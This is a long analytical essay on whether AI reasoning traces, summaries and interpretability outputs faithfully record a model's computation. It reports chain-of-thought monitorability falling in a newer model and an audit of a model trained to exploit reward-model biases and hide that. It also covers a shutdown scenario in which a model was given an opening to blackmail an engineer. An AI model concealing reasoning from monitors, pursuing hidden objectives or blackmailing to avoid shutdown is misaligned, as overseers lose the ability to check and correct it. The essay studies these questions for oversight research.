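To test level 1, they needed cases where the model couldn't have known the answer in advance. They kept only those in which the model, when it had to answer without reasoning, gave the target answer with a probability below 1 per cent. They then removed one attribute of the patient, such as sex, and measured how much the rate of correct diagnoses fell:

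R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Here p₁ is the rate of correct diagnoses with the attribute and p₀ the rate without it. If the rates were 50 and 40 per cent, R would be 0.2, meaning that the attribute influenced at least a fifth of the correct diagnoses. That influence should then appear in the reasoning for at least a fifth of them. If it appeared in only 1 per cent, the monitorability score would be 0.01/0.2, or 0.05, out of a maximum of 1.

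The tests covered four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families. On a difficult diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19 per cent of the correct answers that required reasoning, and a clinical attribute influenced at least 24 per cent. The reasoning almost never mentioned either influence. The models can't have been justifying answers they already had, so the explanation Emmons and colleagues gave for earlier failures doesn't apply.

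The experiment shows that an attribute influenced a certain share of answers, but not which ones, so it can't establish that any single chain of thought left something out. It also assumes that an attribute with a substantial overall effect was a key factor in the computation. Bürger and colleagues don't expect a text to list every influence, since a complete list would amount to copying out the whole computation. They also don't reject the argument from necessity. They expect monitoring to work at level 3 if the property takes enough consecutive steps to process, although even then the model isn't strictly forced to describe those steps in its text.

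### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

As models improve, the argument from necessity applies to fewer tasks, because a more capable model can do more without written reasoning, the kind that is easiest to monitor. OpenAI reported a change of this sort when it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its *Safety overview* (2026) stated that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Astra's chain of thought was less likely to include incriminating information.

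OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the measurements, in which Astra performs a task and the monitor, GPT-5.6 Sol, answers a question about what Astra did. Some questions are about whether a hint or another deliberate change influenced Astra's answer, and others are about which steps Astra took or whether its output has a certain property. The score depends on both how often the monitor detects the property when it is present and how often it correctly reports its absence, so a monitor can't score well by always reporting that the property is present.

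On average across all the tests, Astra's chain of thought was less monitorable than Sol's at most lengths. Most of the difference arose because Astra's reasoning was often shorter, and sometimes empty or nearly empty, which left the monitor little to read. The difference shrank when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of similar length, and in several tests it mostly disappeared.

In two tests, the gap remained even when the reasoning was longer. One involved health questions in which the patient expressed an opinion, and the other involved destructive actions. OpenAI's change to the task shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. The hint experiments showed the same pattern.

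A monitor that saw only actions and final outputs did better with Astra than with Sol. Part of that improvement was real, because Astra's answers acknowledged the influence of the change more often in two tests. Other gains came from errors by the monitor or quirks of the tests. When the monitor could see everything, including the reasoning, it still generally did worse with Astra than with Sol.

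OpenAI also measured how well its models follow instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as using only lower-case letters. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9 per cent of cases, Sol in 16.1 per cent and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7 per cent. The wording of the reasoning has therefore become easier to change without changing the task. This weakens the case for treating the reasoning as a record, because the computation should determine a record's content.

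OpenAI is confident that changes to the model's architecture did not cause this increase in control. It found that the increase correlated with a growing ability to act or answer without written reasoning. It also reported that when a task requires reasoning, Astra doesn't seem able to hide it. Both findings fit the view that it matters whether the model needs written reasoning for the task, though a correlation across a few models can't establish this. OpenAI is now investigating alternatives, including monitoring activations.

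### Summaries in place of the raw text

The tests above mostly used the raw chain of thought, which most users of commercial models never see. Anthropic's current documentation says that no setting returns the raw text, and OpenAI doesn't expose it either. Google's *Gemini thinking* says that the Gemini API outputs only a summary. But OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how developers can work with the full reasoning of gpt-oss, a model they can run themselves. And in mid-2025, according to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 still returned its full reasoning, while the newer Claude 4 models returned summaries.

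According to Anthropic's guide, the user's chosen model writes its reasoning and a different model condenses it. The user receives this summary as it is written, but the first model never receives it. When the conversation continues, the user's software sends back an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which Anthropic's server decrypts for the model to use. Most newer Claude models show no reasoning text by default, so users have to request the summary.

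The raw chain of thought has a special claim as a report because it is also a step in the computation it describes, whereas a summary is only a description written by a different model. The summary is an interpretation by the definitions used here, since the second model partly determines its content and wording. OpenAI's guide refers to "concise" and "detailed" summarizers, so the summary's length depends on the summarizer as well as on the reasoning.

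OpenAI's guide includes a sample summary for the question "What is the capital of France?" It is written in the first person, which can make it easy to forget that a summarizer wrote it. The summary mentions adding a hint of the city's charm to the answer, but the answer is just "The capital of France is Paris." A reader can't tell whether the model considered the addition and decided against it or the summarizer introduced the idea.

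Anthropic says that summarization preserves the key ideas, but gives no figure for how well. Its guide describes the full reasoning as restating the problem, trying approaches, checking results and abandoning paths that fail. The summary of the divisor problem contains only the successful calculation. The raw text may have had no false starts, or the summary may have left them out. Users can tell that something is missing because the provider bills them for all the reasoning tokens, but the token count doesn't show what was omitted.

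The only direct comparison available is small. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found that the raw reasoning of Claude models on programming problems was about five times as long as the summaries. It also compared summaries with raw text for 18 mathematics problems solved by Claude Opus 4.8 and 15 solved by GPT-5.6 Sol. In nine of the 18 Claude cases, the raw reasoning stated the answer before deriving it. A summary that rearranged those steps would mislead readers about whether the derivation produced the answer. Neither the comparison nor the providers' guides give a general error rate for summaries.

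Reasoning summaries are sometimes missing. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a reply describes this as known behaviour under certain conditions, particularly when the model has access to tools. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes Britain's AI Security Institute, which found that up to 80 per cent of summaries were missing in tests on long simulated cyber tasks. The institute also found Astra's raw reasoning more compressed and sometimes harder to interpret.

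The hint test is therefore harder to interpret when it is repeated on summaries. If a summary doesn't mention the professor's opinion, the model may have left it out of its written reasoning or the summarizer may have dropped it, and only someone with access to the raw text can tell which.

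## The case that a report can be a faithful record

A thermometer reading is a human-readable record even though it uses a scale that people chose. A room at 20 degrees Celsius is also at 68 degrees Fahrenheit, but once a thermometer has one of those scales printed on it, the temperature of the room determines the reading. Anyone who doubts the thermometer can put it in melting ice, where it should show 0 °C.

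People who think a report of a computation can be a faithful record can argue that its vocabulary works like the scale on a thermometer. Humans choose the vocabulary, but if it keeps the same meaning from one activation to the next, it limits what the report can express, while the activation determines which of the possible reports appears. On this view, a report must depend reliably on the model's internal state, and someone must be able to check it in cases where the answer is known. It doesn't have to be complete, just as a thermometer can be accurate without measuring humidity. Some noise is also acceptable, so an NLA can describe one activation differently on different runs, provided the descriptions agree on the main points.

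*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) discusses an example that comes close to a faithful record. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello. They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that use the network's activations to answer a question, such as whether there is a black tile on square e4. The researchers could check the answers against the true position. When they altered the activations to correspond to a white tile on e4, the network's moves changed to suit a white tile. The report "there is a black tile on e4" was therefore checkable, and it described something the network used. But each probe answers only one question, and the researchers need to know the correct answers before they can train it.

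### Thought logging

Chalmers wants something much more general, which he calls thought logging. A thought log would be a running list of a system's propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is the case. His sample log for a chess program lists, in order, the goal of winning the game, a judgment with probability 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. An ideal log would also show which earlier entries led to each later one.

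He argues that a list of active concepts is not enough for safety work. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even a complete proposition doesn't show the system's attitude toward it, because a system that represents an earthquake may believe one has happened or may be trying to cause one.

The idea goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1974 imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and having to work out what Karl believes, desires and means. Lewis suggested a format for the results. Each entry would give a proposition, whether Karl believes or desires it, how strongly, and at what time. He didn't consider this a real-life task, because nobody has all the physical facts about a person, but researchers can have nearly all the computational facts about an AI system.

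Chalmers thinks a log is possible mainly because there could be a complete theory of what gives an internal state its meaning. Someone who had such a theory and knew everything relevant about a system could derive the system's attitudes. A log of those attitudes would be a record in the sense used here, because the state and the theory would determine every entry.

Nobody has such a theory, as Chalmers acknowledges, and one may not be possible. Existing theories mostly combine two ideas. One is that a state represents whatever it carries information about, so a unit that responds to cats represents cats. The other is that a state's meaning depends on what the system does with it. The first idea works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, and the second often leaves more than one possible meaning for a state.

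The log would also be infinitely long, because a system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. Chalmers suggests logging only the attitudes active at the time, or only the most significant ones. The second option requires somebody to choose a measure of significance, which brings back some of the writer's discretion that the theory was supposed to remove.

Another difficulty is that meaning may depend on a system's surroundings. In a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam, a distant planet is just like Earth except that the liquid in its oceans has a different chemical composition. People there also call it "water", but they mean a different substance than we do, even though nothing in their heads differs from ours. If this is right, nobody could write a full log from a model's activations alone. Chalmers proposes adding facts about the environment, or settling for descriptions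 such as "the clear liquid around here". Some of a system's propositions may not be expressible in any human language, and he thinks researchers may need new notation for those.

He also finds that every current method falls short. Chains of thought consist of sentences and sometimes include goals and probabilities, but they are often unfaithful and leave out important attitudes. Sparse autoencoders can find concepts that nobody thought to look for, but they don't show how these concepts combine into propositions or whether the system believes or wants them. A sophisticated AI system could also find ways to evade logging altogether.

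Chalmers wrote this more than a year before Anthropic published its work on NLAs, which provide part of what he found missing. NLAs produce sentences without needing a prepared list of questions. But their training rewards only reconstruction, so a description will distinguish a belief from a goal only if the distinction helps to rebuild the activation.

### Russian replies to English prompts

Early training checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an NLA on one such conversation, its descriptions repeatedly presented the user as someone whose first language was really Russian. The prompt's mention of vodka was probably not the cause, because "Russian" appeared in the descriptions before the model reached that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced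 "vodka" with "champagne".

They then examined five conversations in which the model had switched languages, one each to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, and counted how often the descriptions named each language. The descriptions named the language of the eventual reply well before the model started using it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. If the NLA just tended to mention foreign languages, the others should have appeared too.

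These mentions kept appearing, often without any plausible cue in the prompt, which led the researchers to suspect that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the replies in the original language. A model trained on such examples would learn to detect faint signs of a user's "real" language and reply in it. The researchers later found training data that matched this description.

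Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used an NLA to investigate "answer thrashing", in which Opus 4.6 kept giving a wrong answer, such as 48, although its written calculations led to 24. They suspected before using the NLA that the model had memorised mathematics problems with incorrect answers.

### The hidden-objective audit

In the language-switching case, nobody knew the cause in advance. For a more controlled test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a model in which Marks and colleagues had planted a hidden objective. Marks's team first trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about a fictitious University of Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. These included a preference for recipes containing chocolate and an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. The team then trained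 the model to exploit 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it had no knowledge of the earlier paper describing the target model. It had to find and report the root cause of the target's odd behaviour. Depending on the condition, it could talk to the target, run an NLA or a sparse autoencoder on the target's activations, and search the target's training data. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports. To succeed, the auditor had to establish that the target had learned about the biases as a documented phenomenon, not just that it tended to put chocolate in recipes.

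According to Anthropic's summary of the work, auditors without access to the training data found the hidden motivation 12 to 15 per cent of the time when they had an NLA. Without one, they found it less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, the auditor got the target model to display one of its quirks, ran the NLA on the reply, and found descriptions of the behaviour as something like a known reward-model bias.

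The sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help in any condition. It produced features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that auditors could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the target's own data, including the invented documents. Here both the autoencoder and the NLA were trained only on general data.

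When the auditor could search all the training data, the NLA still raised the success rate. When the auditor could search only the data from the first stage, which contained the invented documents, search alone did as well as search with an NLA. The auditor typically searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. Auditors with this smaller collection did better than those with all the training data, who tended to look in the second-stage data instead. The NLA therefore helped when the relevant documents were missing or hard to find. Anthropic notes that real cases might be like this, because the data that misaligned a model might be extremely rare, or no specific data might be responsible.

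At least 85 per cent of audits failed even in the best case for the NLA, and some design choices favoured success. The researchers read activations from just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned particular biases but not reward models. They also added a clause to the grading rules to credit evidence from the model's internals, because the earlier rules had undervalued it. They adjusted the rules until the grader agreed with two authors on 22 reports, then used the same rules for all runs.

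The most serious complication is that the NLA started as a copy of the target. Its training texts never mentioned the Oxford paper, but its weights already contained what the target had learned about the paper. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the result as the NLA drawing out the target's hidden knowledge, but the result doesn't show how much of that knowledge came from the activation and how much from the verbalizer's own weights. This may not matter to an auditor who wants to know what the target has learned, but it matters a great deal for the claim that the text records what was in a particular activation.

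### What a model can put into words

A method published in July 2026 avoids this problem because no language model writes the report. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for internal states that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it actually does so. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in an activation affects what the model is likely to write, now or later:

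J = E[ ∂h_final / ∂h ]

scores = W · norm(J h)

Here h is an activation at a chosen layer, and h_final is the last layer's activation at the same position or a later one. E is an average over positions and a thousand prompts. W is the set of weights the model uses to convert its last activation into a score for every token, and "norm" is a rescaling the model applies just before that step. The result is a ranked list of words from the model's vocabulary. Once the researchers have computed J for a layer, the same activation always gives the same list, so the lens is more like a thermometer than an NLA is.

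The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered "Soccer", "soccer" ranked high on the lens's list. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains, in a summary for general readers, that the lens might have picked up activity that tracked the answer without affecting it, like a scoreboard at a game. So the researchers replaced the soccer direction in the activations with an equally strong rugby direction, and the model named rugby.

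They found the same dependence in reasoning that the model never wrote down. A model has to identify the animal before it can complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". "Spider" appeared on the list even though it was in neither the prompt nor the answer, and replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts of this kind, swapping in a random replacement from the same category produced the expected new answer in 70 per cent of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

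These verbalizable states are a small part of the model's internal activity. Typically about 25 of the lens's directions are active at once, and together they account for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the activations. The researchers also built a fuller representation of each concept from the model's activations when someone asked about it, then split it into a verbalizable part, which made up 6 to 7 per cent of the variation, and a remainder. Swapping in another item's verbalizable part put that item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when the remainder was swapped.

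When the researchers suppressed the most active verbalizable directions, the model still wrote fluently, classified texts and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. But under the strongest suppression, its accuracy on problems with several unspoken steps fell to near zero. A list of verbalizable words may therefore be a good guide to this kind of unspoken reasoning, but it can miss information that the model uses for more routine work. For example, the model counts the characters in a line to decide where to break it, but the count doesn't appear on the list unless someone asks for it.

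Even a correct word on the list can mislead a reader about how the model produced its output. When the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared whether its task was to name the language or to continue the text. Replacing it with "French" changed the model's answer when it had to name the language but had no effect on the continuation, which stayed in fluent Spanish. The word correctly described the passage in both tasks, but the model used the corresponding internal state only to name the language.

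*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains outside experts' comments on these results. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reproduced the core findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He considers the evidence for some kind of internal working memory compelling, but he expects the lens to produce many false positives and to be useful mainly for suggesting hypotheses. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache point out that people often give fictitious accounts of their own mental processes. They suspect a similar gap between account and process in language models, and cite the research behind the 36 + 59 example.

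The lens is also limited as a tool for thought logging because it lists single tokens, so it can't express a proposition or show whether the model believes it. In a model that, like the audit's target, was trained to exploit reward-model biases, the lens listed "reward" and "bias". This supports the NLA's findings by a different method, but the two words alone don't show that the model was pursuing a goal.

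### Whether a true discovery makes a report true

A report can lead to a true discovery without being true itself. A witness who gives the police the wrong name may still send them to the right house. How strongly a discovery D supports a sentence S depends on the ratio

P(D | S is true) / P(D | S is false)

If the discovery would have been about as likely had S been false, the ratio is near 1 and the discovery is little evidence for S.

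In the language-switching case, the researchers confirmed that some training examples paired English prompts with foreign replies. The NLA's text contained a different claim, that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. Even if the activations represented only that the reply would be in Russian, and the verbalizer added the claim about the user, the text and the count of language names would have been much the same. The researchers would have had the same reason to suspect the training data and would have found the same examples. Their discovery therefore doesn't show whether the activations represented the user as a native Russian speaker or only the language of the reply.

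Defenders can reply that this objection is weaker when a discovery is very specific. A vague or false description would rarely lead an auditor to conclude that a model has learned about documented biases in reward models, and auditors who had neither an NLA nor access to the training data almost never did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that an unprompted description is stronger evidence than an answer to a question. An activation oracle asked whether the user is Russian could guess yes, but an NLA gets no such hint. They concede that a verbalizer's description could in principle include inferences that go beyond the activation, and that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given description.

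A stronger reply is to check the description itself by another method. In one test, researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that instead of the tool. The researchers then traced the computation with a separate technique and found that features for "ends with 91" were active while the model was still reading the problem. These features influenced the final answer more than the tool's result did. This independent evidence supports the NLA description of the process, not just a discovery that followed from it.

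Defenders also limit their claims. Anthropic reads NLA descriptions for themes rather than single claims, and tries to confirm findings independently before fully trusting them. This is sensible, but it weakens the comparison with a thermometer. People can rely on a single thermometer reading without a second instrument because earlier checks have established how far off it is likely to be. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have no comparable calibration for their measurements of whether a model believes it is being tested, and recommend using these measurements only to compare one condition with another.

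## The case that every report is an interpretation

Nothing determines which words go with the numbers in an activation in the way that a thermometer's scale determines which number goes with which temperature. The writer of an NLA description therefore has to supply part of its content. Four independent arguments start from this fact, and not all of them apply to every kind of report.

### Identifying a state and characterizing it

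Šekrst and Geld distinguish two kinds of claim in an NLA description. An identifying claim picks out one internal state from all the others, and a characterizing claim describes what that state does in the computation. In one of their examples, a description links an activation to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the link to those words to produce roughly the right activation. If so, deleting the claim about softening bad news would not lower the score. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would not lower the score either, as long as the reconstructor still produced much the same activation.

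Šekrst and Geld's main example is the Dallas prompt. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" features and activated features for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento", so an internal state representing Texas does contribute to the answer. Šekrst and Geld compare two descriptions of that internal state, "the state where Dallas is" and the nickname "the Lone Star State". Both are true of Texas, but the first also shows how the model got from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. A reader who had only the nickname would not learn why the model was representing Texas. If a reconstructor recovers only what the two descriptions have in common, they get the same score, and training does not favor the more informative one.

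The underlying distinction comes from the logician Gottlob Frege, who in 1892 separated an expression's reference, the object it picks out, from its sense, the way it presents that object. In the standard example, which *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) also uses, "evening star" and "morning star" both refer to the planet Venus but present it differently. The philosopher Saul Kripke added in 1980 that a description can fix what a term refers to without giving the term's meaning. The length of a particular stick in Paris once fixed the length of a metre, but pointing to the stick doesn't explain what a metre is. Similarly, an NLA description can fix which activation it is about without explaining what the activation does.

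The Texas example is idealized, as Šekrst and Geld acknowledge. A real activation at that position contains much more than Texas, so the two phrases would lead to different reconstructions. Also, "the state where Dallas is" isn't a claim about the model's reasoning. Readers infer the step from Dallas to Texas because they know the prompt. The bad news example is clearer because its second half is a claim about the computation.

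Defenders of NLAs can point out that editing a description sometimes changes the rebuilt activation enough to change what the model writes, so at least some of the words matter. Šekrst and Geld accept this but reply that a word's effect on the score depends on how it changes the rebuilt activation, not on whether it correctly describes what the original activation does.

Denamganaï tested a related weakness on a released NLA for a small Qwen model, using activations from 40 conversations. The reconstructor stood in for a human reader, and a description counted as better if the reconstructor used it to produce an activation closer to the original. The NLA's own description beat descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. He then had another model change single claims in the NLA's descriptions, for example by changing only the word "trademark" to "copyright". The unaltered descriptions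 beat these versions only 60.2 per cent of the time. This second test covered just 35 conversations, and the 95 per cent interval, from 47.1 to 72.8 per cent, includes the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

The descriptions reliably showed which conversation an activation came from, but the reconstructor barely distinguished a description from a copy with one false detail. But all the altered details concerned the input. Denamganaï did not test claims about what a state does, which are the claims that worry Šekrst and Geld.

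This argument applies to text whose only check is reconstruction, and it shows that a good reconstruction score doesn't support characterizing claims. Those claims could still be true and testable, and Šekrst and Geld themselves propose conditions under which readers should accept them. The argument doesn't apply to the Othello probes, where researchers knew the board position and could change the activations to see what the network did.

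### Several explanations for the same evidence

A second argument is that even good evidence may fit more than one account. In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who has to translate an unknown language without a dictionary or a bilingual speaker. A rabbit runs past and somebody says "gavagai". *Does Meaning Evolve?* describes how the linguist guesses that this means "there is a rabbit" and checks on later occasions whether the word and the animal occur together.

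Even if speakers always use "gavagai" when a rabbit is present, the word might refer to the attached parts of a rabbit, or to a brief stage in a rabbit's life, because wherever there is a rabbit there are also rabbit parts and rabbit stages. A linguist could point twice and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that one. But the linguist must first decide which of the speakers' expressions means "the same", and someone who thinks "gavagai" refers to rabbit parts can translate that expression as "part of the same animal" and explain the same answers. Two complete translation manuals could therefore fit everything that speakers say and do, and still differ on what the words refer to. Quine concluded that no further fact makes one manual the right one.

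*Concept Alignment* (2024) argues that people understand each other because they share a structure of concepts, not just the same words. That shared structure may be enough between two people, but the paper treats it as something developers still have to achieve for an AI system.

In 1973, Donald Davidson extended Quine's problem from words to beliefs. If someone says "Es regnet" on a dry day, they may wrongly believe that it is raining, or the sentence may mean something else. An interpreter therefore has to work out beliefs and meanings together. According to *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation* (2019), Davidson wanted a theory that shows how the meaning of a sentence depends on its parts and that an interpreter can test against the available evidence. The theory gives the conditions under which each sentence is true. For example, "Es regnet" is true if and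 only if it is raining. The interpreter starts by assuming that most of the speaker's beliefs are true, but more than one combination of beliefs and meanings may still fit the evidence.

*What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) compares Quine's linguist to engineers trying to work out what an AI system is referring to. Šekrst and Geld give the example of a state that is active whenever a prompt mentions Dallas, Houston or El Paso. The state could stand for Texas, for exactly those three cities, or for large cities in the southern United States. Prompts that mention a small town in Texas or a large city in Georgia would rule out some of these options, but Quine's point is that some alternatives might fit the results of every such test.

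As Chalmers notes, Davidson's interpreter has access only to behaviour, and Quine's project belongs to the same tradition. But researchers can inspect and alter every number inside a model, so one might expect them to be able to settle which explanation is correct.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked this with networks so small that they could list the possible explanations. Their first network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Several algorithms can compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and accepts either. The two algorithms reach the same answers through different intermediate steps.

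An explanation of the network had to specify both the algorithm and where in the network its steps take place. Méloux and colleagues searched for explanations in two ways:

- They listed every part of the network that could compute XOR by itself, with the rest removed, and found 85. For each part, they then looked for ways of treating its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the neurons' activations. There were 535.8 ways per part on average, or 45,543 in total.
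- They started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that could correspond to their steps. The test was whether changing the neurons had the same effect on the output as changing the matching step in the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

The paper counts two explanations as incompatible if both explain the same behaviour with the same kind of simplification, but give different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. By this definition, most of the 45,702 explanations were incompatible, although each had passed its test perfectly.

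The problem grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first kind of search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. The first search never produced a unique explanation, and the second did so for fewer than 2 per cent of the networks. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four functions. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 parts in its last few layers alone that reproduced the behaviour.

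These are still tiny networks, and nobody can run a full search on a language model. Méloux and colleagues concede that the problem might disappear in larger models, but think someone would have to show that it does. They also discuss stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out.

Each of the 85 parts of the network can compute XOR by itself, and the explanations conflict only if each is presented as the way the network actually computes its answer. Someone who wants to predict or control the network may not need to choose between them, a position Méloux and colleagues consider reasonable. They compare it to physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe different underlying quantities but give identical predictions.

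NLAs have a similar problem with their own test, the reconstruction score. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, the NLA that learned from false summaries scored almost as well as the ordinary one. Both described an activation from a passage on strength training that breaks off at "exer", and both quoted the last fragment correctly. The ordinary NLA described the text as marketing for exercise rehabilitation, while the other described it as being about a book on exercise design. Anyone who reads the passage, though, can see that it isn't about a book. Many accounts may pass one test and fail another, so how many remain depends on which tests people use.

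### Self-knowledge as interpretation

A third argument comes from psychology and applies most directly to a model's own explanations of its behaviour. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have no direct access to the processes behind their judgments, and that when asked for their reasons, they work them out from the situation and from general beliefs about how decisions happen. In one experiment, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly preferred the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position as a reason.

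Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected a year later that this kind of evidence compares one person's explanation with an effect measured across a group. The position of the stockings influenced many shoppers, but any given shopper may have chosen for the reason they gave. The experiments by Bürger and colleagues on medical diagnosis have the same limitation.

Petter Johansson and colleagues avoided this problem in 2005 by recording each choice. Participants saw two photographs and chose the more attractive face. In some trials, the researchers secretly swapped the photographs and asked participants why they had chosen the face they had rejected. Many didn't notice the swap and gave reasons. The researchers later compared the wording of these explanations with that of explanations for real choices and found relatively few systematic differences, so a listener couldn't rely on how an explanation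 sounded to tell whether it was true.

In another well-known case, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux studied a patient whose surgeons had separated the two halves of his brain. They showed a chicken claw to the half that controls speech and a snow scene to the other half. The patient pointed to a chicken with one hand and a shovel with the other. He explained the shovel by saying that people use one to clean out a chicken shed. The half that controls speech had not seen the snow, so it supplied a reason that fitted the chicken claw.

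The philosopher Peter Carruthers concludes from such findings that people learn their own beliefs and intentions with the same ability they use to understand others, by interpreting behaviour and other cues. Šekrst and Geld think that the verbalizer in an NLA fits this picture even better than people do, because it is a separate model that interprets a stored activation afterwards, in a way it learned from another model's summaries. They also apply the approach of Daniel Dennett, who treats a person's report as evidence of what the person believes about their own mind and leaves open whether the belief is correct. An NLA description would then be evidence of how the verbalizer responds to an activation, and researchers would need other methods to find out whether the description is accurate.

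Some reports of mental activity are more reliable than others. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued from 1980 onwards that people can often report the information they are attending to while they work on a task. Explaining why they did something is less reliable because it requires further inference. A person who multiplies 17 by 6 aloud may correctly report "sixty plus forty-two" and still be wrong about why they chose that method. In 2011 Mark Fox and colleagues combined 94 studies and found that only thinking aloud had no detectable average effect on accuracy, but that performance changed when participants had to describe or explain their thinking. Rebouillat and colleagues (2021) found that participants' reports reflected both the brain's internal evidence about a decision and outside feedback, and that misleading feedback mattered more when the internal evidence was weak. This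 counts against the idea that people make up their explanations entirely.

A language model's chain of thought is the nearest equivalent to thinking aloud, because the model writes it while it works. An explanation requested afterwards is closer to the kind of report that Ericsson and Simon distrusted. The verbalizer's reports fit neither category well, because the verbalizer never worked on the task. Šekrst and Geld warn against applying findings about humans to it directly.

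Evidence from psychology supports the claim that people can give a fluent explanation that is wrong without noticing, but not the further claim that there are no facts for an explanation to get right or wrong. Johansson and colleagues could show that participants were mistaken only because the researchers had recorded which face each person chose.

### Words impose categories

Even a writer with perfect access to an activation would have to describe it in existing words, and those words may divide things up differently from the model. Chalmers discusses a feature that researchers labelled "sycophancy", which is active when an earlier Claude model flatters its user. The label suggests that the model is using the concept of sycophancy, but a person can be a flatterer without having that concept, and the feature may correspond to a trait of the model rather than something it represents. He also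 points out that animals seem to have map-like representations of places, which sentences can describe only in part.

The vocabulary of belief and desire raises a similar problem. The philosophers Patricia and Paul Churchland regard both as crude terms from everyday psychology that science may eventually replace. They were writing about people, and the terms may suit a language model even less well. An NLA is especially likely to use such language because it learns to write from warm-start summaries. According to *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, the prompt for those summaries asked Claude to "imagine the internal processing of a hypothetical language model". The verbalizer keeps the summaries' style, so it would probably describe even an internal state with no close human equivalent in terms of plans, suspicions and intentions.

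One safety test shows how much the wording of a report can matter. The test gave Claude Opus 4.6 the information that an engineer planned to shut it down and an opportunity to blackmail him. Anthropic quotes one NLA description from the test: "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed that such descriptions become less common when the prompts are more realistic, so some internal state seems to respond to the difference between tests and ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld accept that but question whether the state is a belief about being tested, because a state that responded to artificial-sounding prompts or to the typical format of a benchmark would produce the same pattern.

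The wording can change again when others describe the results. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the verbalizer's texts "explanations". On the same day, Anthropic published an announcement for general readers subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". Anthropic wrote there that the method "does speak for itself", but also warned that explanations can be wrong. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Anthropic’s Natural Language Autoencoders Decode Claude’s Internal Thoughts as Text* then described the method as directly reading the model's "thoughts", and Šekrst and Geld found similar wording in coverage by GIGAZINE and 36Kr. Quantum Zeitgeist also wrote that two Claude models seemed to underreport how often safety testing took place, whereas Anthropic had claimed that the models seemed to believe they were being tested more often than they said so.

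Šekrst and Geld blame the announcement for describing the model's computation as thoughts, but the technical paper's summary also describes cases in which Claude "believed, but did not say" that it was being evaluated. They worry that a regulator who has read about a model's true thoughts will treat a description as testimony, or the absence of a worrying description as proof of innocence.

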